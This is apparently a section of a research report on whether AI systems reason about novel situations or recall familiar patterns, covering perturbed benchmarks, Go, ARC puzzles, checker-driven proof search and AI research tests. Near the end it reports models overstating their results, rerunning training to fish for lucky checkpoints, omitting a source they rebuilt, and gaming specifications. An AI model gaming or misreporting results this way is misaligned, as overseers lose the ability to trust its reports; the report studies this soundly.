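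People do better than such systems at some of these tasks. *NovPhy* tests agents on changed versions of Angry Birds levels, which involve single and multiple forces and objects that roll, fall or slide. Human players attempted the same tasks, and Holder and colleagues report that humans were still better at detecting and adapting to the changes. *NovPhy* is a fair test of quick adjustment to altered physics, but the human players had a lifetime of experience with falling and rolling objects.

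### Does an agent need to know what changed?

Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON's three major evaluations that how well an agent performed after a change didn't depend directly on how accurately it detected the change, partly because the change didn't affect some agents' methods. Describing what kind of change it was didn't significantly help agents adapt either.

HYDRA's mistaken theory about the launcher shows how this can happen. But results from language models suggest the opposite. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer. For each task, they found an assumption behind a successful solution and changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. For example, if a solution saved its results in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if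 the old solution failed and another one worked.

The agents weren't told about the changes. On one of three test sets, GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the original tasks and 74.5% of the changed ones, and the average across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Adding a description of the exact change to the instructions recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average.

The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the last phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to classify changes by the programme's hierarchy of novelty types. A pilot who knows that missiles now reach one cell further can use that to decide where to fly, but knowing only that the change is an "agent novelty" doesn't help with that decision. The language models also received a correct description before they started, while SAIL-ON agents had to spend time finding their own, which might be wrong.

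The language models' main difficulty came after they noticed the change. GPT-5.5 noticed it in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted badly more often repeated the approach that had just failed. A GPT-5.5-based judge identified these stages from the transcripts, so the small differences may not mean much, but the gap between the two models after noticing the change is wide.

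### Changing weights or learning from context

In these tests, a language model reads an error message, proposes an explanation and tries something else. It has no list of adjustable variables, so it can consider causes that no designer listed. Its weights stay fixed, and everything it learns stays in its *context*, the text it is working from. More thinking between commands often helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

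A model's score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, 94.5% to 89.4%, but scored lower on the changed ones, 61.9% to 74.2%.

Another option is to update the weights after a change. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves et al., 2025) describes something close to this. Its system, OTACON, works alongside a program that uses a home's sensors to infer whether someone is cooking, sleeping or doing something else. OTACON measures how unlikely each new sensor reading is under a model of normal life in the home. When the readings become less likely and stay that way, it estimates when the change began and triggers the program to adapt. It outperformed a leading method on eight types of change, and sometimes did better than before the change, which is possible because one type of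 change switches on extra sensors.

OTACON can react to a change without explaining it, but it needs data from after the change. Each home supplied 200 days of readings, with the change between days 30 and 50, and the program received its running accuracy after every guess. A pilot facing a new missile has neither that much time nor that kind of feedback. With *test-time training*, a network adapts sooner by updating its weights on the inputs it is currently handling. It still needs an error signal that is available during use, and an opponent who controls the inputs can influence what the network learns.

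Developers can also train a model in advance to adapt. Singh and colleagues first gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ordinary reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones, so the gap widened. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on new changed tasks reached 29.5%. When they also had the model label each step as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and trained it to work that way, success rose to 37.9%. On a harder set of changed tasks, training with changed versions raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

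That training gives a model both a general habit of checking assumptions and experience with particular kinds of change, and the scores don't separate the two. The tests with larger models are similarly ambiguous. A read-only folder blocks the original solution, but programmers have dealt with read-only folders for decades and written about them at length online. A model that gets around one may have reasoned from how computers work or recalled a familiar fix.

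## Tests of whether language models apply concepts or recall patterns

A right answer alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recalled something familiar. One reason is *shortcut learning*, in which a system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. The fighter jet's rule of staying 50 km away from a launcher was also a shortcut.

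To test whether a language model applies a rule or relies on shortcuts, researchers can change the surface details of a problem, for example by giving a familiar school problem new names and numbers. The model should do worse on the new version if it relies on resemblance to the original, but not if it applies the rule. Researchers can also change the rule while the problem looks the same, for example by asking for an ordinary-looking sum in another number system. A model that relies on recall will tend to give the old answer. Both tests assume that the changed problem is no harder than the original and that the model has understood the change. Most disputes about these tests concern one of those assumptions.

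### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. So 35 + 47 is 83, because 5 + 7 is twelve, or one nine with three left over. Someone who recalls ordinary addition will answer 82.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models sums in base 9, and ten other tasks whose usual rules they had changed. To check that the models understood each new rule, they also asked an easier question under it, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The researchers told it to think step by step on the main tasks.

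| Task | Changed rule | Correct, usual rule | Correct, changed rule | Correct on the easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Predict what a program outputs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
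| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4 could always name the new squares of the knights and bishops, but it could hardly use that knowledge to follow four moves.

GPT-4's results across number systems suggest that its accuracy depends on how familiar the base is. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. When GPT-4 answered without thinking step by step, it got 82% right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, so distance from base 10 can't explain the difference.

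Other results from the same study suggest that GPT-4 does more than recite. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it was given sixteen worked examples. Models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too, which suggests that some of the skill transferred. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

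Later models start from higher scores but show the same kind of fall. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the behaviour of programs with 99.1% accuracy, but lost about a fifth of that when the researchers altered the test cases. Its reduced score was still higher than GPT-4's score on unaltered programs in 2023, although the two tests used different programs. Small models fall further. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning answered questions containing a rule that contradicts known facts. Scores fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models went back to the facts they had memorised.

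### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school math problems, was for years a standard test of mathematical reasoning. By 2024, models scored so well on it that researchers suspected the problems had appeared in their training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times, keeping the steps to the solution the same.

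For 21 of the 25 models tested, accuracy on the original problems was in the upper part of the range for the new versions. The drop on the new versions was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding conditions to a problem also lowered accuracy, but it makes the problem harder for anyone.

In their most quoted test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem first usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results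 as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi test allows another reading, though, because nearly every number in a schoolbook problem is meant to be used, and a pupil might also suppose that the small kiwis don't count.

The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 of the models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the 2024 paper had stated, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One of the affected models, Phi-2, did as well on the new versions as on the originals when it could write a program to do the arithmetic,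 so its difficulty was with the arithmetic rather than with working out which calculations to do. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which learned patterns seemed the best explanation.

With only 100 original problems, the test could not reliably detect a drop of a few points, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant remarks, which had caused the largest drops. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant context to the same 100 problems. GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed, but that of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

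### Stranger surfaces and stronger models

School problems have become too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used problems from AIME, a hard American contest for high-school students, and changed how the text was presented in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell by 53% and 47%. But Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, so size and general ability don't explain all of the differences. The gap between Claude and the other two leading models more likely reflects how each copes with oddly arranged text than how much mathematics it understands.

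Robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to all others. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points when it used extended reasoning, the largest drop of any leading model in the comparison. Its accuracy on clean text was nearly the same with and without extended reasoning, so the added reasoning made it more fragile. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a typo that changes a number or a key word changes the problem.

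A low score can also mean that a model worked only briefly on each problem. *A2RBench* (2026) tests models on abstract rules for strings of symbols, and swaps the symbols for others to see how much a model depends on familiar ones. On a set of 108 puzzles, GPT-5 solved 38% using about 3,200 tokens per puzzle, while the later GPT-5.4 solved only 23% using about 1,000. GPT-5.2 used as few tokens as GPT-5.4 but solved 18%, so token use doesn't fully explain the differences in score.

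### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Most of these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call *chain of thought*. The steps might be reasoning, or they might only imitate reasoning in the training text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied this in a toy language so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They trained small networks from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so DATA becomes QNGN. The other moves the first letter to the end, so DATA becomes ATAD. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate steps and then the answer.

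The networks were right every time on combinations they had been trained on. Networks trained on every combination except moving a letter twice got only 0.01% of answers right on problems that required moving a letter twice. Their written steps were correct in all of these cases, but the answers didn't follow from them. The two operations give the same result in either order (DATA becomes NGNQ both ways), and networks trained on only one order always gave the right answer for the other but always wrote the wrong steps. Networks trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

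Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. For their networks, failure on the missing combination is good evidence of that, since the networks had seen both operations. Some of the other tests are less fair. A network trained only on the letter replacement has never been shown what the second operation does, and a person with the same training would fail too. Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It gives an upper limit on the average error on new problems, equal to the error on old ones plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. The actual error can be below that limit, so a large distance doesn't mean the network will fail.

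The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two large models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the toy language. But the finding may not carry over to leading models, which have practised an enormous variety of tasks and can be given a new operation in words. The small networks had learned only two operations, so nothing in their training rewarded a general idea of "do this, then that". Adding the missing combination at a rate of about 1.5 in 10,000 training examples was generally enough to correct their failure.

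Other small networks have done better with different training. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that networks trained on worked steps learn to combine facts in new ways, at least within one kind of task. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a network trained on chains that needed at most four steps handled test problems that needed up to eleven. Good results need as much scrutiny as bad ones, because a combination that looks new may be equivalent to one the network met in its training, as with the two orders of operations above. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer without intermediate steps may come from tests with this flaw. The "mirage" study is best read as showing the effects of narrow training. It is weak evidence about large models, some of which have since proved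 previously unproved theorems.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, posed a second challenge to chain of thought. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models solved small towers reliably, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the towers grew, even when the prompt included the solution method.

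Alex Lawsen replied within days in a short paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen first objected that models had to list every move, which could exceed their output limits. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves. At a rough guess of ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, models wrote a correct one. Lawsen also objected that some puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The study had counted models' failures on these unsolvable puzzles as failures to reason.

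Both objections are right, but they don't explain all of the results. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had collapsed by the time the puzzle reached about ten disks, although the solution needs only 1,023 moves and fits within the limit. Models also failed at river crossings that do have solutions. Many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model's ability to write one is poor evidence of reasoning.

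A simpler explanation for much of the collapse is that models slip at a small, constant rate, and a single slip counts as failure. A model that knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong would complete seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would have the same problem. Slips can't explain the models' difficulty with short river crossings, which fits better with that puzzle being rarer in their training text.

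### Chess with unfamiliar boards

GPT-4, a general language model, was close to guessing when it had to judge whether a sequence of four chess moves was legal after knights and bishops swapped places. The network of Mészáros and colleagues, which was trained only for chess, nearly always chose a legal move from shuffled starting positions. However, the tasks differ, since the network had to find only a single legal move.

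The network was less successful at strategy. In full games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back rank, it adapted its play somewhat but was weaker than programs that search ahead. Learning a game's rules in a general form is separate from learning to plan in it, and tests on language models have found the same division in Go.

### One stone in Go

A move in Go is an *atari* if it leaves an enemy group with a single liberty, so that the next move could capture it. The definition is exact, and moving one stone elsewhere on the board can change whether a move is an atari. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used this fact to build 1,000 pairs of positions for *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. In each pair, a certain move is an atari in one position but harmless in the other, where a single stone stands on a different point and the threatened group has an extra liberty.

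One study tested LoGos, a language model with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained to play and discuss Go, after it received further training on Go terms. The model had to judge whether a move was an atari in each of two paired positions. It judged both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs, while random guessing would get both right in 25%. In 58.1% of pairs, it called the move an atari both times.

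LoGos was right about 73% of the real ataris but only 40% of the harmless moves paired with them, so it was mostly responding to groups that looked short of liberties. Accuracy on the real ataris alone would not have shown this. LoGos's accuracy on real ataris also fell with the size of the group, from 70% for two stones to 58% for five or more, as one would expect if it wasn't counting liberties. KataGo is a far stronger player, but its trouble with rings of stones also seems to have involved a wrong count of liberties.

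The wrong label was associated with wrong decisions. The harmless moves were serious mistakes. Where LoGos called such a move an atari and clearly preferred one of two candidate moves, it preferred the mistake 91% of the time. It had such a clear preference in only about one position in nine, and the study can't show that the label caused the preference. The study also covers only one small model, so it is weak evidence of what the largest models would do.

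### Finding the move that saves the group

A life-and-death problem in Go requires the player to recognise a threat and then find a move that saves or kills a group whatever the opponent replies. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 600 of these problems in two forms. In one, the model chose the first move from four options, and in the other it had to find the move itself. They compared the models with KataGo, run at 200 visits, and with a simple tree search that uses no neural network.

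| System | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Unguided search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Taking away the options hurt every system. Bai and colleagues argue that the models know something about good shapes but organise their search badly. To measure this, they turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of moves and replies and computed

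search efficiency = 100 × [0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R)]

where W is the share of the analysis spent on wrong first moves, F is how often the model examined the right move first, and R grows the later it gets to the right move. On easy problems with four options, Kimi-K2.5 spent 67% of its analysis on wrong moves and scored 39.9. Without options, it spent 82% on wrong moves and scored 26.4. When the researchers went through the wrong answers by hand, the largest groups were problems of search. The model never looked at the right move, gave it up too soon, or accepted a weak reply by the opponent as the best one.

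Search efficiency rises and falls with accuracy, but some correlation is expected because a model that considers the right move first is more likely to choose it. Results on the hard problems also suggest a lack of knowledge. The models scored only 33 or 34% with four options, where guessing gives 25%, so they could barely identify the right move even when it was listed. Some errors were more basic, such as losing track of which stones were on the board.

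The comparison with KataGo is more favourable to language models than the paper's summary suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo by 65% to 49% on easy problems when no answer options were given, though KataGo could play anywhere on the board and may sometimes have preferred a move outside the problem. On hard problems, KataGo was more than twice as accurate as Gemini. Still, Gemini, a general model with no special training in Go, found the key move in most of the easy problems, while the unguided search almost never did.

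### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

Go has centuries of published games and problems. François Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that such a record would be of little use (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after, and must work out what happens to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours, with 0 for an empty square. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones:

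```
Example 1    3 3 0 0 1   →   3 3 0 0 0
             3 3 0 0 0       3 3 0 0 0

Example 2    0 2 0 4 4   →   0 0 0 4 4
             0 0 0 4 4       0 0 0 4 4

Test         5 0 1 1 0   →   ?
             0 0 1 1 0
```

In both examples, the larger shape stays where it is and the smaller one disappears. Position doesn't explain this, because the larger shape is on the left in the first example and on the right in the second. Colour doesn't either, because the larger shape is a different colour each time. The answer to the test therefore keeps the block of 1s and removes the 5.

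Keeping the shape with the highest number fits both examples equally well, and on the test that rule would keep the 5. People who see colours are unlikely to think of it, but a model that reads numbers might use it. If the test had shown a single 1 and a block of 5s, both rules would have given the same answer, and a model using the shortcut would have passed.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the organisers' cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average participant solved about 60%. Early reasoning models solved almost none. By February 2026, Google had reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model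 that found the right move in 19% of the hard Go problems.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids of the earlier tests with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. People could complete all of the games, while the best models of the time scored below 1%. Newer models have come out since, so that figure is not an estimate of what AI can do now. The format is closer to meeting a new opponent than the earlier ones were, because the player gets no worked examples.

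### Right answers from the wrong rule

Scores on these puzzles count right answers, regardless of how the solver reached them. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules models gave for their answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles, each based on one basic idea such as "inside" or "above". Models had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether the rule captured the intended idea.

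When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the rules they stated relied on surface features more often than people's did, so accuracy overstated how well the models had grasped the ideas. Accuracy dropped sharply when the grids came as images. Many of the stated rules were right, but the models failed to carry them out, so their low scores understated what they had grasped.

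The method depends on the model having used the rule it states. The networks that wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer show that a model may not have done so. People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer, so the comparison is useful but inexact.

### Do people show the same fall?

People also do worse when a familiar rule appears in unfamiliar form. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D always has a 3 on its back. Most choose D and 3, but the answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic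 is the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found that language models and people both reason better about such problems when the content is realistic.

Part of people's original score probably depended on familiar content. The standard that some of these studies apply to models would instead imply that most people don't reason about conditional rules at all. If the new version is no harder, a fall in a language model's score also shows that part of its original score depended on familiar content. It doesn't show that the model has no general rule, since a model that drops from 99% to 80% is still right in most of the changed cases. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model is using a rule either, because the changed version may also resemble something in the training data.

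Researchers mostly don't know whether people's scores would fall as much. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect new names in a problem to confuse a schoolchild with real understanding, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in base 9 under time pressure but would catch up if they had time to think and revise. They didn't test people either. Their result with worked examples suggests that GPT-4 could catch up too, though it needed someone to supply sixteen correct solutions under the new rule. A commander who meets a tactic for the first time has no such examples to give it.

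## Where reasoning has gone beyond known examples

A system can sometimes handle a new rule without worked examples if it can test its own attempts. It proposes an answer, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the system uses the result to improve its next proposal. The most striking AI results of 2026 came from problems where this loop works well.

### Why a checker makes unlikely ideas usable

A language model on its own tends to give the answers that its training made probable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model finds the right idea for a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 and usually offers the same familiar but wrong idea. Asking it many times and taking the most common answer doesn't help, because the familiar idea wins the vote. With a checker that never makes mistakes, the right idea only has to come up once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently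 of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001, this is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000.

The checker has to be very reliable because it has to check far more wrong ideas than right ones, just as a novelty detector has to process far more familiar situations than new ones. In this example, if the checker accepts every right idea but also 1% of the wrong ones, only 9% of the ideas it accepts are right. That share rises to 91% if it accepts only 1 in 10,000 wrong ideas.

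Revision can sometimes find a solution that is too unlikely to reach by repeated guessing. If a solution needs five steps and the model has a 1% chance of finding each, it will guess all five together once in ten billion attempts on average. If a checker can judge each step separately, the model needs an average of about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in all. A proof checker gives this kind of feedback by pointing to the line that fails, whereas the result of a lost game doesn't show which move was responsible.

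Checking a solution can also be far easier than finding one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their 668 places. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids.

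### Writing a program or predicting the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared solving puzzles with and without a checker by training two versions of the same 8-billion-weight language model on the same puzzles, which were in the style of ARC-AGI-1. One version wrote Python programs that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A computer ran the programs on the worked examples, discarded those that failed, and applied the rest to the test grid. The other version predicted the test's "after" grid directly, with no way to check its guess. A combined system used the programs if any fitted the examples, and otherwise used the direct prediction.

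| Solver | Share of 400 puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Writing programs (20,000 per puzzle) | 38.0% |
| Predicting the grid directly | 43.0% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The two methods solved noticeably different puzzles. Programs did better at counting, exact calculation and combining several ideas, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Li and colleagues retrained both methods many times from different random starting points, and each kept solving roughly the same puzzles, so the difference wasn't due to chance. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public competition, likewise found that all the top entries combined the two approaches.

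Programs were competitive only with many attempts per puzzle. When Li and colleagues cut the number of attempts from 20,000 to a few hundred, programs solved 14% of these puzzles, against 32% for a reduced version of direct prediction. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples still gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In the invented puzzle from the previous section, the rule "keep the shape with the highest number" would pass such a check because it fits the examples as well as "keep the largest shape" does.

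The system started from 160 human-written programs that solved training puzzles. Language models remixed these into 400,000 new programs, which could combine ideas in ways no person had written down, though most of the ideas came from people. Both versions of the system beat people on the puzzles people found hardest and lost to them on the easiest, which suggests that the 160 programs left out some concepts people find obvious.

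### New theorems

Mathematics has the best way to check results of any field in this report. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If the theorem has been translated into Lean accurately, a proof that passes is correct, however unusual its method.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from a well-understood set, these zeros were known to lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis states that they all lie on its centre line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release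 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Contamination can't explain this result, because nobody had found a proof in 167 years.

It also wasn't an isolated success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

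djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, single objects that break a general claim. A system with enough computing power might find those by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

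The same batch gives a rough idea of how often the method fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly one in eleven. About 27% of those results covered only special cases, and about 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. A mechanical checker matters so much at this scale because an unaided reader would have had to find such errors among 722 papers.

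### How much of it recombines known methods

Some problems listed as "open" can be solved by recalling existing work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. Others were thought likely to be solvable with modern techniques that Erdős never knew. A system that has read most of the literature has an advantage on both kinds.

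The evidence suggests that AI systems reached the harder results by combining known tools in unexpected ways. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, it brought deep results from class field theory, a part of number theory, into combinatorics. That page, written before the autumn results, concluded that AI had so far relied on existing ideas and techniques, "often in creative and unexpected ways". Within a week of the proof's publication, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

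The October batch included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which excluded zeros from the outer quarter of the strip. Nobody had previously excluded them from more than a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in the proof's methods. The paper does prove a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but presents its main contribution as getting two existing methods of comparison to work together. Still, the number theorist Frank Calegari thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without the full hypothesis.

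The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in two of the October proofs. It replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages. Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems "could not be farther apart", and that mathematicians themselves are said to use the same few tricks again and again. Aaronson (2026) goes further in *The Mathocalypse* and credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand.

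These proofs took more than pattern recognition, even though their parts are familiar. Matching a problem to past examples suggests the usual tools for it, but these proofs needed tools from elsewhere and a reason why they would fit, which is what this report means by conceptual reasoning. I don't think the evidence settles whether AI has invented a concept as new as the zeta function once was. Only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can rarely trace where an idea came from or how many others failed first.

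### Inventing a training method

AI systems did much less well in a test from machine learning itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which a model has to invent a way of training language models that matches a recent human invention it hasn't seen. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

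Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. A generous count raises this to 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could already see. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026), which is effectively zero.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless change look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If someone runs an unchanged method 20 times and reports only the best score, that score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true average. Many retries with a noisy checker therefore select for luck, whereas Lean accepts an unlikely proof only if it is valid.

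Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, so for them the task was closer to recall. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as having one.

One task is a small sample. The comparison is also harsh on the models, because SDPO is a published success picked from the work of many researchers, most of whose ideas achieved less, while each model had to produce a success on demand. Still, the models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and found nothing comparable.

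Other studies found more progress where experiments were quick and precise. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system that proposed ideas, tested them and revised the best ones found a training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard baseline. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Earlier models mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. The evaluators ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error of the average about 14 times smaller than that of a single run. Fable was also good at specification gaming, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task without serving its purpose.

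### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

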